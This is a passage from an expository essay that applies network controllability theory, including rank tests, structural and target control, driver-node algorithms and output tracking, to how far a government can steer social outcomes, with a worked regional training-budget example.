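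Measures of satisfaction have a worse problem, because a government may be able to change what people want. Let s be the level of employment that southern workers aspire to, and let the outcome be x3 − s, where x3 is actual southern employment. If southern employers stop hiring trainees, the training budget no longer affects x3. But if the government also has a publicity campaign that lowers s, it can still steer x3 − s, so the outcome still counts as controllable even though the government is only persuading people to expect less. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which would make such campaigns more effective.

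Listing x3 and s separately exposes the trick, because the levers then move the two outcomes along only one direction, aspiration. But someone then has to model how aspirations form.

Philosophers such as Martha Nussbaum respond to the general problem of adaptive preferences by basing the list on what every person should be able to do and be, whether or not they currently want it. Good health would then stay on the list even if people had resigned themselves to dying young. But somebody still has to choose the list, and people who disagree with it can fairly call it paternalistic. A permanent list would also block good revisions. For example, the OECD lowered its threshold for harmful fine-particle pollution from 10 to 5 micrograms per cubic metre after the World Health Organization responded to growing evidence of harm at low concentrations.

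A reasonable compromise is to keep calculating the score with the old list after adopting a new one. If the score rises only under the new list, people may have learned something or given up, and it is worth finding out which.

### Privacy and self-rule

Some goods depend on how people make decisions, so the final value of a variable cannot capture them. Suppose an elected parliament sets the training budget for ten years. In another version of the country, an AI system sets the same budgets without consulting anyone. The test gives the same result for both countries, because the matrices A, B and C and every value of x and y are the same, even though people in the second country have lost their say over the budget.

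The official lists include indicators of people's say in decisions. The OECD's headline indicators include voter turnout and the share of people who feel they have no say in what the government does, which was more than half in 2023. New Zealand has a domain called "engagement and voice". These are worth measuring, but they make strange rows of C, because a state that could set turnout at any level, including zero, would pass the controllability test. A state with full control over privacy could likewise determine exactly how much others know about each citizen, so its citizens would have no privacy they could rely on.

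A better approach is to record who holds each lever. Let the row r define an outcome that should be up to the citizen, such as who may read her medical records, and let B_g contain only the columns of B for the government's levers. She is protected from the government if rA^kB_g = 0 for every k, which means that its levers never affect that outcome. Ideally, her own levers would also pass the rank test for r, so that she can steer the outcome herself. This captures part of what privacy means, but requiring exactly zero influence is too strict, because almost any public policy slightly affects who knows what about whom. A looser standard would need a threshold for acceptable influence, which the rank test does not provide.

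### Rights, limits and revising the list

Rights can also forbid certain levers. Suppose the law requires equal treatment of the regions and therefore bans a separate employment budget for the South. We can represent the ban by deleting that budget's column from B. Without that budget, the government can't steer the gap, so a country that respects the right gets a lower score than one that ignores it. A measure of human control would have to fix the permitted levers before comparing countries or years, because otherwise a country could raise its score by repealing rights.

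Other rights limit what may happen to people along the way. A right might, for example, require that employment in either region never fall more than one unit below the baseline. For regions that keep 0.5 and 0.6 of their employment, the earlier plan exceeds this limit a hundredfold. If the plan is scaled down to stay within the limit, it raises northern employment by only 0.01. The rank is still 4, so the test would miss most of the effect of such a right.

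Rights don't resolve every disagreement either. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that if at least two people each have the right to decide one personal matter, their rights can conflict with the principle that a unanimous preference should prevail. Someone still has to decide whether the rights or the principle should take priority.

If people can revise C's list of outcomes whenever it stops matching what they value, a bad list may be only a temporary mistake. One could try to make this power an outcome too, by adding a state variable for the contents of the official list and testing whether voters can steer it. But whoever can edit the list can delete that row, along with any row added to protect it. The power to revise can also be used either to add outcomes or to remove them, and New Zealand's Parliament did both when it added wellbeing duties in 2020 and removed them in 2026.

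It is more practical to publish, next to any score, who can change the list of outcomes and how. New Zealand's voters can vote out the lawmakers who dropped the wellbeing duties, but the officials who choose the OECD's headline indicators answer to voters only through member governments.

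## Finding which points of a network can steer which targets

Even with the target outcomes chosen, the rank test needs a numerical strength for every link. Researchers who study a cell or an economy know, at best, which things affect which, and even a good estimate of the strengths may not be accurate enough. Pickard, Mao and Chen (2026), in *Structural Controllability of Large-Scale Hypergraphs*, recall a result by Lee and Markus: if the levers of a linear system cannot control its whole state, some arbitrarily small change to the matrices A and B makes full control possible. In the training example, raising the share of employment that the South keeps each period from 0.5 to 0.5001 is enough, and nobody can measure an economy that precisely.

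In 1974, C.-T. Lin suggested relying only on what people are likely to know, which is where the links are. In his approach, each entry of A and B is zero if there is no link and otherwise a number that can vary independently of the others. A property is structural if it holds for almost all values of these numbers. A set of target nodes is therefore structurally target controllable if, for almost all link strengths, the inputs can bring those nodes to any chosen values.

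A single set of strengths that passes the rank test is enough to prove this. Take employment in the two regions. Let a and b be the strengths of the links from training places to northern and southern employment, and let r2 and r3 be the shares of employment that the North and the South keep each period. The determinant of a square matrix is a number that is zero exactly when its rows are not independent. For the two regions, the determinant of the first nonzero columns in the rank test is

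ab(r3 − r2).

Every such determinant is a polynomial in the link strengths, so if it is nonzero for one choice of strengths, it can be zero only for exceptional choices, such as r2 = r3 here.

The two regions therefore pass the structural test, although the country in the example fails the ordinary one because both regions keep exactly the same share, 0.5. Which result is more useful depends on why the shares are equal. If they are equal by coincidence, they will soon differ slightly, and the government will gain the nearly useless control that required a budget of −100. But if one national rule on dismissals fixes both shares, they cannot vary independently, so the structural test does not apply.

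A structural failure is more informative than a pass. If the pattern of links fails, the targets fail the rank test for every choice of link strengths, so measuring the strengths more accurately cannot change the result. Ramos, Aguiar and Pequito (2020) note in *Structural Systems Theory* that structural results are only qualitative. Calculating how much effort steering takes requires the strengths.

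### Covering the targets with paths and cycles

The links in the training example look like this:

```
budget → training places → northern employment → northern tax revenue
               ↓
       southern employment
```

Each variable also has a link to itself, because it keeps part of its value.

A classic condition, which follows from work by S. Hosoe in 1980, uses only such a drawing. Suppose every node can be reached from a lever by following arrows. Then the targets are structurally controllable if they can all be covered by paths and cycles that have no node in common. Each path must start at a different lever. A cycle is a loop of arrows, and a node's link to itself counts as one. Paths and cycles may also pass through non-target nodes.

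For the training budget, one path covers training places, northern employment and northern tax revenue, and the South's link to itself covers southern employment. Together they cover all four variables, so the budget structurally controls the whole state. The condition works because a push reaches the nodes on a path at different times, so the government can set them separately by timing its spending. A cycle passes a push back to itself at its own rate, which is how the small difference between 0.5 and 0.6 separated the regions.

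Now suppose that no variable keeps any of its value. The links from each node to itself disappear, and the only path can follow just one branch at the fork, so it cannot cover both regions. In this case, the government cannot steer them separately.

The condition also misses some targets that the government can steer. Without the links from nodes to themselves, no single path covers both southern employment and northern tax revenue, because they lie on different branches. But a budget change takes two periods to reach southern employment and three to reach northern tax revenue. The government can therefore set the budget in one period to steer revenue and in the next to steer employment, so that both reach their targets in the same period.

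### The k-walk rule

In *Target control of complex networks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2014) turned this observation about timing into a rule they called k-walk theory. A driver node is a node that a lever acts on directly. One driver node can control a set of targets if each target is a different number of links away from it. The driver itself is at distance 0.

The proof starts by sorting the targets by distance and writing out their rows in the rank test. A path's strength is the product of the strengths of its links, and the entry for a given period is the sum of the strengths of all paths that take that long. A row's first nonzero entry therefore appears when a push first reaches the target by a shortest path. If all the distances differ, these first entries fall in different columns, so the rows are independent.

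In a directed tree, the rule finds every set of targets that a driver can control. The driver reaches each node by exactly one path, so each target's row of the controllability matrix has only one nonzero entry, in the column for its distance from the driver. Two targets at the same distance have proportional rows, so the driver cannot set both independently. It can therefore control at most one node at each distance.

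Outside trees, targets that break the rule may still be controllable. Suppose again that the variables in the training example keep none of their value, but that northern workers' spending also creates jobs in the South. A change in the budget now reaches the South after two periods directly and after three periods through the North. With every link at strength 1, the first three entries of the northern row are (0, 1, 0) and those of the southern row are (0, 1, 1). The rows are independent, so the government can steer both regions even though they are equally far from the budget. The path-and-cycle condition is also met, because one path now runs through training places, the North and the South.

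### The greedy algorithm on seven nodes

The k-walk rule covers only one driver. To choose several, Gao and colleagues adapted a method for full control that Liu, Slotine and Barabási had published in 2011. That method pairs as many nodes as possible with a source, which is a node that links to them, and uses each source only once. The nodes left without a source must be controlled directly.

Gao and colleagues illustrate their version on a network of seven nodes. The following links reproduce the steps they describe:

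```
1 → 2
1 → 3 → 4
    3 → 5 → 6 → 7
```

Full control needs three driver nodes. Node 1 must be one because no other node feeds into it. Node 1 can independently steer only one of nodes 2 and 3, and node 3 can independently steer only one of nodes 4 and 5, so one node from each pair must also be a driver. One possible choice of drivers is 1, 3 and 5.

Suppose instead that the targets are nodes 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. The algorithm pairs these with sources, then looks for sources of those sources, and so on. Any node left without a source becomes a driver.

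| Round | Nodes that need a source | Pairs | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 1→2, 3→4, 5→6, 6→7 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 1→3, 3→5, 5→6 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5 | 1→3, 3→5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 3 | 1→3 | 1 |

Only node 1 is ever left over, so one driver is enough for the five targets. Each round goes back one step in time. Node 7 must receive its push from node 6, which must receive it one period earlier from node 5, and so on back to the driver. The k-walk rule gives the same answer, because the five targets lie at distances 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 from node 1.

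The older path-and-cycle approach needs three drivers even for these five targets, because no single path can cover all of them. But using a single driver requires much larger lever settings. In a simulation by Gao and colleagues, the levers moved the nodes from 0 to 10. The plotted scale for the lever settings runs from −4 to 6 when three drivers control the whole network, and from −200 to 300 when one driver controls the five targets.

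The algorithm is called greedy because it chooses a largest possible set of pairs in each round, regardless of the effect on later rounds, so it may select more drivers than necessary. Gao and colleagues say they have proved that the selected drivers can always control the targets, but the procedure as they describe it needs another check when the network has cycles. Suppose that nodes 1 and 2 link to each other and node 1 is the only target. The algorithm pairs node 1 with node 2, then node 2 with node 1, and so on forever. No node is ever left unpaired, so the algorithm never selects a driver, even though controlling node 1 requires one. Checking that every target can be reached from some driver would catch this mistake, and Gao and colleagues mention such a check for full control.

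Montanari, Duan and Motter (2023), in *Target Controllability and Target Observability of Structured Network Systems*, still recommend the algorithm as an efficient, approximate method for any network, but for target controllability they separately require a path from a driver to every target.

### The hardness of finding the fewest drivers

Pairing methods quickly find the smallest number of drivers needed for full structural control, even in networks with hundreds of thousands of nodes. Targeting only some nodes usually reduces that number but can make it harder to find.

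van Waarde proves that finding the fewest drivers is NP-hard for a stricter kind of target control. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a method that solves all cases of such a problem in a time that grows only as a power of its size. This does not make every case difficult. One could solve the seven-node example by trying all the sets of drivers, but there are only 127 of them. A network with 100 nodes has about 10^30.

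The stricter kind requires control for all link strengths in a certain class, rather than almost all. In that class, the effects of the shortest paths between two nodes never cancel out, for example because all links between nodes have positive strengths. The k-walk rule then guarantees control without exceptions, because the first entry in each target's row is never zero.

With several drivers, van Waarde first colours the drivers black and all other nodes white. Whenever a black node links to exactly one white node, the white node turns black too. If every node turns black, the drivers control the whole network whatever the link strengths. Otherwise, a similar test groups the remaining targets by their distance from the black nodes. In the seven-node network with node 1 as the driver, the colouring stops immediately because node 1 links to two white nodes. But the targets 2, 4, 6 and 7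 are all at different distances, so they pass the test. To choose drivers in larger networks, van Waarde combines an optimization program with a greedy search, which may not find the smallest set.

### Results for 19 real networks

Gao and colleagues wanted to know whether controlling part of a network saves a proportionate number of drivers. Let f be the fraction of nodes that are targets, and let α(f) be the number of drivers they need, divided by the number needed for full control. If half the nodes need half the drivers, α(0.5) is 0.5. Gao and colleagues call a network neutral when α(f) = f, and define its efficiency as

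E = 0.5 − ∫₀¹ α(f) df.

Scores range from −0.5 to 0.5, with 0 for a neutral network. A positive score means that target control usually needs fewer drivers than the neutral rule predicts.

They estimated E with the greedy algorithm for 19 networks, using either randomly chosen targets or connected clusters of targets:

| Type of network | Number of networks | E, random targets | E, clustered targets |
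|---|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation | 4 | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Trust between people | 2 | −0.15 and −0.10 | −0.03 and 0.01 |
| Food webs | 4 | −0.10 to 0.14 | −0.09 to 0.07 |
| Power grid | 1 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Metabolism | 3 | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Electronic circuits | 3 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Nervous system of a worm | 2 | −0.05 and −0.03 | 0.16 and 0.19 |

The two trust networks are the only social networks in the study, and they have the two lowest scores for random targets. One contains 32 college students and the other 67 prison inmates. The students' score of −0.15 means that, averaged over all sizes, target sets needed 65% of the drivers required for full control, compared with the neutral 50%.

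However, these scores are very weak evidence about societies. Full control of the student network takes only six drivers, and the number needed for any set of targets must be whole. If a network with six drivers followed the neutral rule but rounded up, it would score −0.08. For the inmates' network, which needs nine drivers, the same calculation gives −0.06. Rounding could therefore explain about half of each bad score. The greedy algorithm may also overestimate the number of drivers, which would lower the scores further.

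A low score does not mean that a network is hard to steer, because E compares target control with full control of the same network. One yeast gene network scores 0.01, but full control of it requires drivers at 96.5% of its 4,441 nodes. Controlling a randomly chosen half of its nodes would take roughly 2,100 drivers. Controlling half of the students would take at most six, so the student network is easier to steer despite its lower score.

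The same problem affects Gao and colleagues' more ambitious claim that real networks are optimized for this kind of control. They rewired the real networks at random while keeping the number of links at each node, and 17 of the 19 originals scored higher than their rewired versions for random targets. But five of the rewired networks got the lowest possible score, −0.5, because a single driver could control all their nodes. Such a network still needs one driver for any smaller set of targets, so target control can't reduce the number of drivers. These five comparisons show that rewiring made full control easier, not that the original networks were better suited to steering.

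In simulated networks of 10,000 nodes, clustered targets generally needed fewer drivers than scattered ones. Target control also tended to be more efficient in networks with a few highly connected hubs than in networks with evenly spread links, provided nodes had many links on average. Hubs made full control harder, however. These results are more informative than those from the two trust networks because they don't depend on a few dozen people, but they still cover only networks with random links and linear effects.

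Montanari and colleagues later chose 5% of the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* as targets, and the greedy algorithm selected drivers amounting to 1.5% of the network. Gao and colleagues had found that full control needs drivers amounting to 16.5%, so the neutral figure for 5% of the neurons would be about 0.8%. The network is worse than neutral in this case too, but it still needs few drivers.

### Exact conditions and a failed conjecture

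Gao and colleagues left open which sets of targets are controllable in networks with cycles. There was already reason to expect this to be difficult, because in 1990 K. Murota and S. Poljak had found upper and lower bounds on how many independent outcomes the levers could steer, and a counterexample to a conjectured exact condition.

In 2019, S. Moothedath and colleagues proposed a new test for whether levers can steer a set of target nodes. It lists the lengths of the paths from a lever to each target, up to the number of directions in which the levers can generally move the whole state. It then tries to assign every target a different length. A complete assignment is called a perfect matching. The researchers showed that a perfect matching is necessary for steering the targets, and conjectured that it is also sufficient.

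Peruzzo, Baggio and Ticozzi (2025), in *Finding Conditions for Target Controllability under Christmas Trees*, refute the conjecture with a network of five nodes. One lever pushes nodes 1 and 3, which have the following links:

```
1 ⇄ 2
4 ← 3 ⇄ 5
```

The targets are nodes 1, 3, 4 and 5. Pushes can travel around the cycles, so several path lengths are available for each target:

| Target | Path lengths up to 4 | Length in the matching |
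|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2, 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2, 4 | 4 |

The four targets have paths of different lengths, so they pass the test. But nodes 4 and 5 both receive everything from node 3, so starting from the baseline, they always move in the same proportion, whatever the strengths of the links. The levers can therefore move the four targets in only three independent directions. The matching assigns node 4 a path of length 2 and node 5 a path of length 4, but the lever cannot use these paths separately, because any push that reaches one node reaches the other at the same time. This is the same fork as in the training example, and adding cycles upstream does not remove it.

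Montanari and colleagues had proposed a different condition in 2023 that correctly rejects this set. It requires a path from a driver to every target, and every group of targets must have at least as many direct sources as members. Levers also count as sources, and only the parts of the network on a path from a driver to a target matter. Nodes 4 and 5 fail the second requirement because they share a single source.

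This condition is necessary and sufficient when each lever acts on only one node and either every target has a link to itself or some choice of link strengths makes A diagonalizable.

These restrictions matter even in very simple networks. Suppose that southern employment in the training example raises southern tax revenue, just as northern employment raises northern tax revenue, and that no variable keeps any of its value. The targets are the two revenues. They meet the 2023 requirements because northern and southern employment are their separate sources and the budget can reach both. Yet both revenues are three links from the budget, so the government cannot control them separately under the k-walk rule for trees. This example contradicts the remark by Montanari and colleagues that their condition and the k-walk rule are equivalent in directed trees. Peruzzo and colleagues point out that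 the 2023 result does not apply to networks without cycles.

The condition is very easy to meet if every target has a link to itself. Each target is then one of its own sources, so no group of targets can have too few, and the only remaining requirement is that some lever can reach each target. A society where most quantities keep part of their value over time would easily meet the condition, however weak the links were.

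In 2021, J. Li and colleagues published a complete solution for undirected networks, where every link has the same strength in both directions. These networks are a special case, and few public policies work through anything like them. For example, a training programme affects a worker's job prospects far more than one worker's job affects the programme.

In 2025, Peruzzo and colleagues knew of only partial conditions for other networks, and they added one for what they call Christmas trees, which are directed trees with cycles attached. It applies when one lever reaches every node, all the cycles have the same length, and no node lies on or downstream of more than one cycle.

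If the cycles have length r, a push that enters one returns every r periods. We can therefore group the targets by the remainder when their distance from the lever is divided by r. In a simple version of the result, the targets in each group that no cycle feeds must lie at different distances from the lever, and the rest must depend on different cycles. For almost all strengths, each cycle multiplies a returning push by a different amount, so someone using the lever can steer the targets separately by timing the pushes.

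In the counterexample network, this result confirms that the lever can steer nodes 2 and 5 together, because they are at the same distance but on different cycles. Nodes 4 and 5 depend on the same cycle, so they do not qualify. In a larger network, a fuller version of the result identifies eight jointly controllable targets that neither the k-walk rule nor the path-and-cycle condition does. But the new condition is sufficient, not necessary, and Peruzzo and colleagues give a controllable set of four nodes that does not meet it.

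### Group interactions and larger subsystems

All these results assume that the effects of different nodes add up, but some effects need several things at once. A training place may lead to a job only if there is also transport and childcare, so doubling the training places achieves nothing where those are missing.

Pickard and colleagues model group interactions with hypergraphs, in which a single link can join more than two nodes. Their model multiplies the values of a link's source nodes instead of adding them. The levers can act through a group interaction only after they have reached all of its sources. Four source nodes can form 15 groups, counting single nodes, so they might be enough to steer five other nodes independently. In an ordinary linear network, four sources could never do this in a single step.

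The proposed test for full structural control requires that the levers can reach every node and that no set of nodes has too few distinct incoming interactions. If one group affects both regions, the test detects the fork only when those effects are recorded as one interaction with two recipients. If they are recorded as two interactions, the regions meet the second requirement even though they still move in proportion. The main result also concerns control of all nodes, so it does not show which smaller sets of targets the levers can steer.

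*Quiver Semistability and Structured Kalman Decompositions for Networked Linear Dynamical Systems* (Murota and Soma, 2026) addresses networks in which each node is a subsystem with several variables, such as a region with its own employment, wages and housing. The method needs the actual matrices, not just the pattern of links. It records the directions in which the levers can push each subsystem, then adds the directions that arise from the subsystem's own dynamics and from its neighbours, until no new directions appear. If a subsystem is still missing a direction, the levers cannot control the whole network, and the method identifies that subsystem. Murota and Soma say the method extends to cases where only selected subsystems are targets.

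Passing this test does not guarantee control, because the method looks at each subsystem separately. Murota and Soma illustrate this with a fork like the one in the training example. Each node has one variable, which keeps none of its value. The network passes because the lever can move each node, but the lever cannot move the two branches independently.

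## Reaching an outcome once and keeping it there

A government whose outcomes pass the rank test can bring them to any chosen values by some date, but they may not stay there. Suppose the government in the training example starts at the baseline and wants training places, northern employment and northern tax revenue all 1 unit higher after three periods. Budgets of 1, 0 and 0.75 achieve this. It then sets the budget at 0.5, which is exactly enough to keep training places where they are:

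| Period | Budget | Training places, x1 | Employment, North, x2 | Tax revenue, North, x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.875 | 2.875 |

Northern employment and tax revenue both rise to 1.5 in the fourth period, and a different budget for that period would not have prevented either rise. A budget takes two periods to affect employment and three to affect revenue, so by the time the government hits its targets, it is too late to stop the overshoot.

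People usually care about an outcome for longer than one period. They may want to use the levers to hold it at a constant value or make it follow a chosen path over time. Both goals require more than passing the rank test.

### Holding outcomes constant

If training places stay the same from one period to the next, their equation becomes x1 = 0.5x1 + u, so x1 = 2u. In the same way, constant northern employment must be twice the number of training places, and constant tax revenue must be twice northern employment. The government can therefore hold only the values

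(x1, x2, x4) = (2u, 4u, 8u).

It can bring the three outcomes to any combination of levels, but can hold them there only if the levels are in the ratio 1:2:4. It can choose any level at which to hold one outcome, and that choice fixes the other two. Varying the budget over time doesn't help, because constant tax revenue requires constant employment, which requires constant training places and so a constant budget.

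In general, a constant state satisfies x = Ax + Bu. If I − A has an inverse, constant lever settings u eventually produce the outcomes

y = C(I − A)^(−1)Bu.

The matrix that multiplies u has one column per lever, so its rank cannot exceed the number of levers. With careful timing, the government could use one lever in place of three when it only had to reach its targets once, but timing cannot replace levers when the outcomes must stay where they are.

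The ability to hold outcomes is therefore a better guide than the rank test to whether people have lost a means of control. Suppose the government also has a wage subsidy v for the South, which raises southern employment one period later. It can hold southern employment at 1 and northern tax revenue at the baseline by setting v = 0.5 and leaving the training budget alone. Then southern employers replace the subsidised workers with AI systems, and the subsidy stops working. The rank for southern employment and northern tax revenue is still 2, because the training budget alone can bring both to any values once. But the government can now hold both constant only if revenue is twice southern employment, so it can choose only one of the two levels.

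Some outcomes pass the rank test, but a constant budget can hold them only at zero. One example is the rise in northern employment from one period to the next, which equals x1 − 0.5x2. Under a constant budget u, it eventually settles at 2u − 2u = 0. To keep employment rising by 1 unit per period, the government would have to add 0.25 to the budget every period.

An outcome can be held at a target only if the variables that drive it also have the right values when it gets there. To bring northern tax revenue to 1 and keep it there, the government must also bring northern employment to 0.5 and training places to 0.25. Budgets of 1, −0.5 and 0.25 over three periods bring all three variables to these values, and a budget of 0.125 then holds tax revenue at 1. Lazar and Lohéac (2020) study the problem of reaching and holding a target in continuous time in *Output controllability in a long-time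 horizon*, and give a necessary and sufficient condition for doing so. *Output controllability of delayed control systems in a long time horizon* (2022) extends the problem to levers that act with a delay, as most public policies do.

### Following a chosen path

A system has functional output controllability if, starting from the baseline, its levers can make the outcomes follow any smooth path. Brockett and Mesarović introduced the idea as "functional reproducibility" in *The reproducibility of multivariable systems* (1965). Later authors have used the names path controllability, perfect output controllability, right-invertibility and trackability for the same idea or a very similar one.

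The training budget can do this for northern employment alone. Two periods from now, employment will be

x2(k+2) = 0.25x2(k) + x1(k) + u(k).

The government subtracts the first two terms from the value it wants in two periods' time and spends the difference. For example, to hold employment at 1 from the second period onwards, it spends 1, then 0, then 0.25 in every later period. It can make employment follow any other path in the same way, as long as it decides each value two periods ahead.

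In continuous time, the path must be smooth enough for the levers to follow. A finite force cannot make a car's position jump, for example, because it changes the position only by changing the speed. Zamorano and Zuazua (2024), in *Tracking controllability for finite-dimensional linear systems*, express this through the relative degree r, which is the number of times one must differentiate an outcome before the lever appears in the equation. The path must have r derivatives. For the car, r is 2 for position and 1 for speed.

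How smooth a path must be for the outcome to follow it exactly can depend on how finely one models the system. Zamorano and Zuazua approximate a vibrating string by a row of points, with the lever at one end and the outcome at the other. Each added point lengthens the chain between them, so the path must be smoother, even though the string itself is no harder to steer. A social model with more intermediate steps could likewise make an outcome seem harder to steer than it is.

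Two outcomes are harder to control with one input. A driver can bring a car to any position and speed at a given moment, but cannot choose separate paths for the two, because speed is always the rate at which position changes. This limit holds even though the car passes Kalman's test for the whole state, and more engine power would not remove it.

### The transfer matrix

The general test uses the transfer matrix, which describes how outcomes respond to whole patterns of lever settings. In discrete periods it is

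T(z) = C(zI − A)^(−1)B.

It has one row per outcome and one column per lever. Suppose the government multiplies a lever's setting by z in every period. Once the effects of the starting point have faded, the outcomes also grow by the factor z, and each entry of the matrix gives the size of an outcome relative to the lever's current setting. For the training budget, the entries are:

| Outcome | Entry of T(z) | Constant budget, z = 1 | Budget growing by half, z = 1.5 |
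|---|---|---|---|
| Training places | 1/(z − 0.5) | 2 | 1 |
| Employment, North | 1/(z − 0.5)² | 4 | 1 |
| Tax revenue, North | 1/(z − 0.5)³ | 8 | 1 |

The column for z = 1 contains the levels that the government can hold. The last column shows why the outcomes overshot after the third period. One lever can keep these three outcomes equal to one another, but only while they all grow by half every period. If the government had spent 1 in the fourth period, 1.5 in the fifth and so on, the outcomes would have stayed equal and grown without limit.

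The levers can make p outcomes follow any smooth paths if and only if the transfer matrix has rank p for almost all values of z. The matrix has one column per lever, and its rank cannot exceed the number of columns, so there must be at least as many levers as outcomes. This extends to whole paths the economist Jan Tinbergen's rule that a government needs as many policy instruments as targets. For example, steering three outcomes along chosen paths for 100 periods means hitting about 300 numbers, but a single lever can be set only 100 times. Reaching the three outcomes once means hitting only three numbers, so 100 settings are more than enough.

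One can prescribe the paths of at most as many state variables as there are levers, and the system's own dynamics determine the rest. This limit does not depend on assuming that societies are linear. *Exactly realizable desired trajectories* (Löber, 2016) derives it for nonlinear systems in which a lever's immediate effect is proportional to its setting.

The levers must also be independent. A second budget for training places would add a column proportional to the existing one, so the rank would stay at 1. The southern wage subsidy adds an independent column, so the government can make employment in each region follow its own path.

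*Trackability for Discrete-Time LTI Systems* (Kadam and Palanthandalam-Madapusi, 2020) proposes a simpler test: the first nonzero matrix in the sequence CB, CAB, CA²B and so on must have rank p. The paper's example system has two levers, four state variables and three outcomes. This system passes the tests for controlling the whole state and for reaching the outcomes, but fails the new test, as any system with more outcomes than levers must. With one outcome dropped, the levers can make the other two follow any path.

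However, the country with the wage subsidy would fail their test. The subsidy affects the South after one period and the training budget affects the North after two, so CB is nonzero but has rank only 1. The test requires control of every outcome from the first period in which any lever affects any outcome. Kadam and Palanthandalam-Madapusi leave unequal delays to future work. Public policies act after very different delays, so the transfer matrix is the better test for them.

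### Separate routes through a network

In *Functional target controllability of networks*, Commault, van der Woude and Frasca turn the rank of the transfer matrix into a condition on a network's links. For almost all link strengths, the levers can make p target nodes follow any smooth paths if and only if p separate routes lead from the levers to the targets. Separate routes start at different levers, end at different targets and share no nodes.

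In the country with the wage subsidy, one route runs from the training budget through training places to northern employment, and the other runs from the subsidy directly to southern employment. A second training budget would not provide another route, because it too would affect employment only through training places.

The path condition does not depend on links from nodes to themselves, which let a single budget pass the structural test for reaching targets in both regions once. A single budget correctly fails the path condition, because it cannot manage the two regions separately, even if they keep very different shares of their employment each period.

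Surprisingly, the stronger demand makes choosing driver nodes easier. E. Czeizler and colleagues had proved that finding the fewest drivers is NP-hard when the levers need to reach the targets only once. For paths, Commault and colleagues solve the problem with a standard method for finding the largest flow through a network of pipes. They first list the nodes that someone could act on directly, since some may be out of reach for physical or technological reasons. They then:

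1. Split every node into an entrance and an exit, joined by a pipe that carries one unit of flow.
2. Treat the links between nodes as pipes with unlimited capacity.
3. Send as much flow as possible from the available nodes to the targets.

Since only one unit can pass through each node, the largest flow equals the number of separate routes. The Ford-Fulkerson algorithm finds this flow by adding one route at a time and rerouting earlier ones where necessary. Its running time grows at most in proportion to n²p, where n is the number of nodes.

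The problem is easier partly because it always requires at least as many drivers as targets. In the seven-node network from the previous section, one driver could bring five targets to any values once, but making them follow independent paths takes five drivers. The reduction in drivers that Gao and colleagues found through target control depends on people caring about the targets' values only at a single moment.

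The flow calculation also shows which drivers are replaceable. Commault and colleagues give an example with nine nodes, where nodes 8 and 9 are the targets and nodes 1 to 4 are available as drivers. Node 1 is essential because no solution works without it. Nodes 2 and 4 both act through node 5, so either can be used. Node 3 is useless because no route leads from it to a target. The calculation finds the smallest bottleneck nearest the available nodes, here nodes 1 and 5, and an available node is essential exactly when it belongs to that bottleneck. If every employment policy in a country worked through the same large employer, that employer would be a bottleneck, and adding more such policies would not let the government steer a second outcome independently.

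### Paths that are too demanding

A system can pass the path test even if following the path requires ever larger lever settings. Suppose each training place takes one northern worker away from a job, so the number of people at work in the North is x2 − x1. Starting from the baseline, the government wants this number to be 1 unit higher in the next period and to stay there. The only budgets that achieve this are

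−1, −1.5, −2.5, −4, −6.25, ...

Cutting training puts people back to work immediately, but it also reduces later employment, so the government has to compensate with deeper cuts. By the fifth period, northern employment is 8.125 units below the baseline and training places are 9.125 below, while the number at work is still exactly on target.

The government can avoid this if it accepts a bad start. It spends 2 units, then nothing extra, then 0.5 in every later period. The number at work falls to 2 below the baseline for one period and then stays at 1 above it. The first plan would tempt a government that has to show good figures every period. Kadam and Palanthandalam-Madapusi point out that their test does not check whether lever settings stay within bounds, and that a system may pass it while variables outside the list of outcomes grow without limit.

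When following a path exactly is impossible or too demanding, one can aim to stay close enough to it. Zamorano and Zuazua choose lever settings that minimise effort plus a heavily weighted squared distance from the desired path. In one of their simulations, the desired path is a staircase. No ordinary lever setting could follow its jumps exactly, but the outcome still stays near it. They also prove when the levers can bring the outcome arbitrarily close to any path, but this result puts no limit on the effort required.

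A system can fit its targets well on average and still miss one of them badly. Suppose the government wants to hold training places, northern employment and tax revenue all at 1. The constant budget with the smallest total squared error is 1/6, which gives values of 1/3, 2/3 and 4/3. Kadam and Palanthandalam-Madapusi define an index of how closely a system can follow a given path, where a score of 1 means it can follow the path exactly. Over a long period, this target would score about 0.88, even though training places reach only a third of their target.

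### Choosing the right demand

Reaching a target once can be enough if the outcome then stays there by itself. If people eradicate a disease worldwide and it has no animal host, no cases are left to start another outbreak, which is why countries could stop routine smallpox vaccination. But a single country that eliminates measles has to keep cases near zero, because travellers can bring the disease back. Even for worldwide eradication, the rank test doesn't cover what happens before the target date, so a plan could pass it while letting the disease infect almost everyone first.

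People want employment to stay at its target, but the rank test only establishes that a government can bring it there at one moment, such as election day. The training budget can hold average employment at any level, but holding the regions at separate levels requires another independent lever. Most people would probably accept small movements around the target, so employment doesn't need to be exactly constant for them.

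For some outcomes, how a system reaches the target matters as much as reaching it. Commault and colleagues give the example of a patient whose vital signs could become dangerous while moving from one value to another. Carbon dioxide emissions are another example, because warming depends roughly on the total emitted over time. Suppose two countries start out emitting 40 units a year and reach zero after 20 years. The country that cuts its emissions steadily emits about 400 units in total, while the one that waits until the end emits about 800.

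A country could add total emissions to its list of outcomes and use the ordinary rank test to check whether its levers can bring both annual and total emissions to their targets by the final year. If it also wants to protect employment along the way, it needs a path for emissions and employment that people would accept. Functional output controllability requires much more, because the country must be able to make its outcomes follow every possible path, including those on which emissions double every other year. A country could fail that test and still be able to follow every path its citizens would choose.

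## How much effort steering takes

The rank test puts no limit on the lever settings, so a government can pass it even if steering would require a budget that no country could pay for. Sato calls networks with this problem uncontrollable in practice.

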